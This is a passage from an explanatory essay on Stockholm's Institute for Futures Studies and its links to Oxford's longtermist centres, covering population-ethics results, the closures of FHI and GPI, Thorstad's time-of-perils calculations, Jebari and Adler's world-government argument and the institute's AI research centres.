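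Their main tool is a principle called State-Wise Dominance, which says that one gamble is better than another if it turns out at least as well in every possible case and better in at least one. Suppose someone makes a choice before a coin is tossed. If the coin lands heads, the same population will exist whatever they chose, but if it lands tails, their choice determines whether the result is A, A+ or Z, the three populations in the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. If A+ is better than A, the gamble on A+ is better than the gamble on A, because the two are identical on heads and A+ is better on tails. If Z is also better than A+, the gamble on Z is better than the gamble on A+ and so, by transitivity, better than the gamble on A. Each comparison in an impossibility theorem carries over to gambles in the same way, and so does the resulting contradiction.

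State-Wise Dominance is an additional assumption, so one could avoid the contradiction by rejecting it. But then a gamble that never turns out worse than another, and sometimes turns out better, might not be the better gamble. The results also hold if some populations are incomparable, and on several theories that allow for risk aversion. They fail on the original version of prospect theory, but that theory describes how people choose, and few would recommend it as a guide. Arrhenius and Stefánsson also found new problems, because axiologies that avoid a paradox under certainty can face a version of it under risk.

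Three other members of the network, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, wrote *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023). They used dominance principles for individuals and for society to derive the rule of ranking prospects by their expected sum of utilities. Dean Spears, an economist, listed both IFFS and Oxford among his affiliations.

### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

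All these methods assume that the decision-maker can list what might happen. Joe Roussos was working with Steele and Stefánsson on how to choose when an act may have consequences that nobody has yet conceived of. He also had a project on the foundations of longtermism, to which Longview Philanthropy, an organisation that directs donors' money, gave 0.5 million kronor, little more than one per cent of the climate programme's budget. According to the Institute for Futures Studies, the project examined whether cost-benefit analyses of climate change neglect the far future, a question Greaves's paper had raised, and how to change them if they do.

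In slides from 2021, Roussos presented this unawareness as a problem for longtermists that academic journals had hardly discussed. In the worked case, the act might have a one per cent chance of leading to an outcome missing from everyone's list. If that outcome were worth −50,000, the act's expected value would fall from +401 to about −103, but if it were worth +50,000, the expected value would rise. Nobody can estimate the value of an outcome they cannot describe, and longer periods leave more room for such outcomes.

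Longtermists would need an argument to claim that unimagined benefits and harms are equally likely and so cancel out, since an act such as developing a new technology may bring surprises of a particular kind. Greaves and MacAskill's *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) has a section on this issue, under the name "conscious unawareness". Steele and Stefánsson extended the standard Bayesian model of learning to people who become aware of new possibilities, but their model covers how to revise beliefs after a new possibility comes to light, and the longtermist has to decide before then. Roussos's point raises an unsolved problem for longtermism but does not refute it.

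### The *Utilitas* statement

In 2021 the journal *Utilitas* published a joint statement by 29 researchers, mostly philosophers and economists. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, agreed on three claims:

- An approach to population ethics is not inadequate merely because it entails the Repugnant Conclusion. Avoiding that conclusion is therefore not a necessary condition for a minimally adequate approach.
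- Many plausible principles imply the Repugnant Conclusion, but this is no reason to doubt that ethics and value theory exist or are coherent.
- Other properties of an axiology are important and may prove decisive.

The signatories did not endorse the Repugnant Conclusion or the total view, and they took no position on population policy. They also left open whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable, as opposed to necessary. Some agreed because they distrusted intuitions about very large numbers, others because they doubted that "a life barely worth living" has a clear meaning.

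They argued, among other things, that rival axiologies have repugnant implications too. Spears and Budolfson developed this point formally in *Repugnant conclusions*. Suppose that a billion people have already lived, with an average welfare of zero. Adding a million excellent lives at 100 would raise the average to about 0.1, but adding a billion lives at 1 would raise it to 0.5. The average view, which many people favour because it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, therefore implies that adding the billion drab lives is better.

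Four signatories gave IFFS as an affiliation: Stefánsson, Spears, Gustafsson and Tim Campbell. Six gave Oxford: Greaves, Ord, MacAskill, Tarsney, John Broome and Lisa Forsberg. Nobody listed both, although Greaves had a part-time contract in Stockholm. They signed the statement as individuals, not on behalf of their institutions.

Neither Arrhenius nor Bykvist signed the statement, though they may still have agreed with it. Arrhenius's 2011 theorem still applies to someone who accepts all three of the statement's claims, because the theorem does not assume that a theory must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

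When Spears (2021) announced the statement in *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary*, some readers objected to the format. One agreed with every claim but thought philosophers should not settle questions by collecting signatures, and another saw the statement as an appeal to authority. Spears answered that the statement took a substantive position and that joint publications are common in other fields. He cited IFFS as an example of good interdisciplinary collaboration on population ethics. The objectors were right that 29 signatures are little evidence of the balance of opinion, because nobody had counted the researchers who disagreed. But the signatures do show that specialists had come to regard accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, or at least tolerating it, as a respectable position.

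### The Oxford Handbook

*The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics* (2022) collects the field's main debates in 648 pages. Its three parts cover ways out of the paradoxes, the assumptions behind them, and applications such as reproductive rights and disability. The four editors, Arrhenius, Bykvist, Campbell and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, all worked at IFFS. "Oxford" in the title refers to the university press, not to FHI or GPI. Work on the book began before the climate ethics programme, but members of the programme wrote a large part of it.

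The editors did not try to agree on a single message. In an interview about the Institute for Futures Studies' *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*, Finneron-Burns explained that to think human extinction is permissible, someone would have to believe that not bringing people into existence harms nobody, and that human lives have no impersonal value, meaning value that is not value for someone. Arrhenius called the resulting view "rather controversial".

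Greaves contributed the chapter "Optimum population size". The optimum depends on both the axiology and the facts. If the Earth could support eight billion people at a welfare of 50, ten billion at 45 or twelve billion at 35, the average view would favour eight billion and the total view ten billion. This comparison covers only one generation and leaves out the effect on extinction risk that Greaves had discussed in Cambridge.

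## 2023 to 2026: research on the long-term future and AI in Stockholm as the Oxford centres close

In 2023 IFFS set up the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, which had funding until 2025. Its first leader was Karim Jebari, followed by Joe Roussos, who had already studied the foundations of longtermism at the institute. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research*, the centre's researchers would explore six subjects: the management of outer space, the climate crisis and planetary boundaries, stagnation and social collapse, relations between humans and animals, decision-making under great uncertainty, and personal identity and emulated minds. An emulated mind would be a computer simulation of a particular brain.

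Much of this research continued what people in Stockholm were already doing. Roussos and Orri Stefánsson worked on uncertainty, Jebari had wanted to study the collapse of civilisation, and the climate ethics programme had held a workshop on animals. The topic of emulated minds was closer to Oxford's interests. FHI had held a workshop on brain emulation in 2007, and Sandberg and Bostrom had published a technical roadmap for brain emulation the following year.

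The money for Mimir came through Effective Giving, which advises philanthropists, so it may originally have come from other donors. *Verksamhetsrapport 2024* (2025), the Institute for Futures Studies' annual activity report, confirms in a footnote that this funding was for Mimir. In the foreword, Arrhenius credited the centre with findings on how a global system of governance could radically reduce existential risks. But Mimir was one of 74 projects that year, and he thought the institute's biggest advances were in research on democracy, security and social sustainability.

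### Two closures in Oxford

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged, stopped it from raising money and hiring staff. Lead researchers and most of the promising junior ones left, and in late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI had funding but could not use it to hire, so much of the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, had granted it in 2018 remained unspent. One administrator counted 308 emails before FHI could start using a small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved.

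In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough quotes FHI's closing statement, which referred to "increasing administrative headwinds" from the faculty. The university's explanation was less specific. The Oxford Times quoted a spokesperson as saying that Oxford regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. The spokesperson also praised FHI's contribution to its field.

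Sandberg is not a neutral witness, having been at FHI for most of its existence, but he admits that the institute made mistakes. It neglected university politics, misjudged how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew to about 40 people. Three days after the closure, Olle Häggström, the Chalmers mathematician who had worked with Sandberg in Gothenburg, offered a guess on his blog about what went wrong. He suggested that people who think even a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of doom is obviously urgent may find it perverse to justify their work by ordinary academic standards, and that if they ignore those standards for long enough, their relations with the university will suffer. Häggström had no inside knowledge, but his explanation fits the failings Sandberg describes.

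The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025. In its farewell, it gave no reason for closing and did not mention any dispute with the university. It expected interested researchers to continue many strands of its work.

### What came to Stockholm

In the same blog post, Häggström hoped that the minds and ideas of FHI would live on at the institutes it had helped inspire, and named CSER in Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts, GPI and the Mimir Center. Mimir had started the year before FHI closed, and GPI lasted only another 15 months.

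Sandberg did come to Stockholm, where he had begun his career. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Anders Sandberg*, he received his doctorate in computer science from Stockholm University in 2003, with a dissertation on neural network models of memory. He then worked on a travelling exhibition about the brain until 2006 and became a senior research fellow at FHI. IFFS now lists him among its researchers but does not say when he arrived, so he may have joined before FHI closed.

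He is the only one of Mimir's nine listed researchers who came from the staff of FHI or GPI. FHI's largest team, which studied AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The Parfit Memorial Lecture, which GPI used to organise, stayed in Oxford and now appears among the activities in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Annual Report 2026* (2026).

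### The time of perils in numbers

Mimir's researchers also took up a debate about extinction that had been going on at GPI. The philosopher David Thorstad, who worked at GPI, argued that a high risk of extinction often makes reducing that risk less valuable rather than more. He set out the argument in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and developed it in *High risk, low reward* (2023).

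Suppose that every century of human existence has the same value and that humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction in each. The chance of surviving this century is 80 per cent, the chance of surviving the next one as well is 64 per cent, and so on. These chances add up to four, so the whole future is worth only four centuries in expectation.

Halving this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it from 80 to 90 per cent. Survival is worth five centuries, this one and an expected four afterwards, so the extra ten percentage points are worth half a century. If the risk were 2 per cent in every century, halving this century's risk would be worth the same, because survival would be worth 50 centuries but the chance of it would rise by only one percentage point.

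Half a century of life for all of humanity has great but not astronomical value. Even halving the risk in every future century, from 20 to 10 per cent, would add only five centuries.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. On the time of perils hypothesis, extinction risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one, survivors can expect another 999 centuries, so surviving this century is worth 1,000 centuries in all. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, which is worth 100 centuries, or 200 times as much as before.

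The gain depends on how long the perilous period lasts and how low the risk falls afterwards. Thorstad calculated the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. The table applies his formula to a cut of one half, assuming a risk of 20 per cent per century during the perilous period. The values are in centuries.

| Length of the perilous period | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
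|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 centuries | 8.1 | 80 | 800 |
| 5 centuries | 4.4 | 41 | 410 |
| 10 centuries | 1.8 | 14 | 135 |
| 20 centuries | 0.6 | 1.9 | 15 |
| 50 centuries | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before it ends, and making the first century safer hardly changes that. So anyone who believes that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value must also believe that the danger will end soon and that the risk afterwards will be very low.

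### Will the danger pass?

Thorstad doubts there is good reason to expect this. People who think extinction risk is high usually attribute it to powerful new technologies. Later technologies will presumably be even more powerful, which suggests the risk will rise.

Toby Ord answered that humanity may grow wiser, for instance by becoming more patient and united. Thorstad finds this too vague. He grants that a united world would care about everyone's survival, whereas a national government cares mainly about its own citizens. But China and India each contain more than 15 per cent of the world's population. Even for a government with only 5 per cent, uniting the world would make preventing extinction at most about 20 times as important to those in charge. He thinks the hypothesis needs a far larger change.

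Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former FHI intern, more seriously. Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a rational society spends a growing share of its resources on safety. In his model, this can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger. That may be reasonable for climate change, but the people most worried about extinction fear AI and engineered pathogens, and those risks grow with technology.

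Thorstad left aside the argument that AI itself could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks, because he thought it raised too many questions for one paper. The omission is important because AI is also the risk that Ord and others consider the largest.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applied similar reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom had claimed that if Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. That cut is larger than it sounds because it applies to the total risk over ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, humanity would have to reduce the risk to about two in a million in every century.

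Thorstad also examined a proposal to spend $250 billion on preventing biological catastrophes. In one of its models, each additional year of life costs between $31 and $1,600, but that model leaves out other causes of human extinction. If the total risk of extinction is 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to between $12,500 and $625,000, because humanity could avoid extinction in a pandemic and still die out soon afterwards from another cause.

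*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, an essay on an online forum, is a good reply. Thorstad can keep the expected value of prevention low only if the chance of ever reaching a very low risk is close to zero. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the 20 per cent risk will last forever and a 10 per cent chance that it will fall to 0.1 per cent after this century. Halving this century's risk is still worth about ten centuries to them. If the risk would fall to one in a million instead, halving this century's risk is worth about 10,000 centuries.

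Someone who doubts the time of perils hypothesis can therefore still find prevention enormously valuable. But almost all of that value then comes from a scenario they think unlikely, and the less likely it is, the closer the argument gets to Pascal's Mugging. It matters a great deal whether there are positive reasons to expect the risk to fall.

Researchers at GPI also discussed the "hinge of history", the hypothesis that people today live at an unusually influential time. It is related to the time of perils but distinct from it. If the risk of humanity not surviving is 20 per cent this century and 40 per cent in the next, the present is dangerous, but people in the next century may have more influence over that risk. MacAskill's paper on the hypothesis appeared in 2022 in the volume on Parfit's legacy that Campbell co-edited, and Mogensen published a reply in 2024.

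### World government as a way out

Jebari and Adler (2025), in the Mimir Center working paper *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, accept Thorstad's complaint that hardly anyone has defended the claim that risk will fall, and they try to defend it. They argue that a world system of governance will probably emerge within a few centuries and greatly reduce extinction risk. They mean global institutions that make war between states much less likely, have the legitimate authority to settle disputes, and help countries cooperate. The system could be a world state or a close union of states similar to the European Union.

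Such a system would reduce the risk in three ways. It would make a war between great powers less likely, and Jebari and Adler think that only such a war would involve enough nuclear weapons to threaten extinction. It would also end the arms races in which governments neglect safety. The Soviet Union, for example, could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox and accidentally released anthrax spores in 1979. Jebari and Adler expect the same kind of rivalry to make AI more dangerous. Finally, countries that trust each other can act together against pandemics or asteroids. The astronomer Carl Sagan warned that without that trust, a system for deflecting asteroids could increase the danger.

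This is a good answer to Thorstad's figure of 20. He considered how much more a world government would care about extinction, while Jebari and Adler argue that it would remove the rivalry between governments. In an arms race, each government may take risks that all of them would prefer to avoid, however much they care about survival.

Their case that such a system will emerge is weaker, and they draw on three schools of thought in international relations to make it. Some realists argue that nuclear weapons make it too dangerous for states to remain without a common authority. The constructivist Alexander Wendt thinks that people's desire for recognition as equals will lead to a world state, perhaps in about 200 years. Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to bind countries ever more closely. As evidence, Jebari and Adler cite new institutions such as the International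 Criminal Court and the growth of world trade from about 25 per cent of global GDP in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022.

But these trends need not continue. In the foreword that praised Mimir's findings, Arrhenius wrote that Europe was in its worst security crisis since the Second World War. The realist John Mearsheimer objects that states will not submit to institutions that serve as tools of other powers, and that oceans prevent any one state from dominating the world. Jebari and Adler reply that modern weapons make oceans less of a barrier, but they leave liberals to answer the first objection. That objection is more serious because Jebari and Adler's preferred evidence is the growth of institutions.

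The value of prevention also depends on how soon the risk falls. If the risk stays at 20 per cent per century until a world system reduces it to 0.1 per cent, halving this century's risk is worth 80 centuries if the reduction comes after 200 years, but only 14 if it comes after a thousand. Jebari and Adler do not estimate how low the risk would fall. If it fell only to 1 per cent after 200 years, halving this century's risk would be worth about eight centuries. They admit that their argument may not show that humanity will last for a billion years, only that the following centuries, and perhaps millennia, are likely to be survivable.

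Their paper is also limited to extinction. A world government that became a permanent dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe without causing extinction. A full assessment would have to weigh that danger against the wars a world government would prevent.

### Artificial intelligence at IFFS

Jebari and Adler support the existential-risk argument in their paper and treat AI as one of the dangers. Most of the institute's other work on AI concerns more immediate effects. Moa Bursell leads a study of how AI affects hiring in Sweden, and Jason Tucker began one on health care in November 2024. Eva Erman has a six-year project on AI in the public sector, including the question of whether automated decisions by public authorities weaken democratic legitimacy. Swedish research councils and a Wallenberg research programme fund these projects, whereas Mimir depended on philanthropic money.

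Two other projects are closer to FHI's concerns. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher, is studying which components should define artificial general intelligence. Any forecast of when such systems will exist depends on that definition, but it does not settle how dangerous they would be. Jebari works in Erman's project on the future of work and automated public decisions. He also works on "implicit assumptions in the discourse on artificial superintelligence", according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Karim Jebari*. This could lead him to dispute parts of the existential-risk argument while still taking the risk seriously, as he does in his paper with Adler.

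IFFS has also established a centre on emerging technologies called PRESCIENT, short for Prediction, Research and Evaluation of Societal Consequences in Emerging New Technologies. Arrhenius leads it with the sociologist Pontus Strimling. The plans in the Institute for Futures Studies' *PRESCIENT* have four parts:

- Quantitative forecasts of how new technologies will affect jobs, the economy, inequality and social cohesion, with explicit margins of uncertainty.
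- Work in ethics, political theory and decision theory on which futures are desirable and how to decide when the risks are unclear.
- Policy scenarios and recommendations for decision-makers in Sweden, the EU and elsewhere.
- A laboratory where engineers turn the research into open-source models, simulations and other tools.

AI is the main focus, but the centre will also cover biotechnology, quantum computing and robotics. Six of its 18 named researchers also worked at Mimir, including Jebari, Roussos and Sandberg. IFFS does not present the centre as Mimir's successor, and its plans differ from Mimir's in that they do not mention extinction or existential risk and look decades ahead, not thousands of years. They give special importance to safety and to aligning technology with fundamental moral values, which IFFS thinks industry neglects. Research on those questions could still reduce existential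 risk.

The centre intends to cover most of its costs with long-term grants, so that funders and markets do not determine its research. It also plans projects with companies, under clauses meant to protect its neutrality. These clauses may matter a good deal, because one of the partners it names is DeepMind, which develops the kind of AI the centre will assess.
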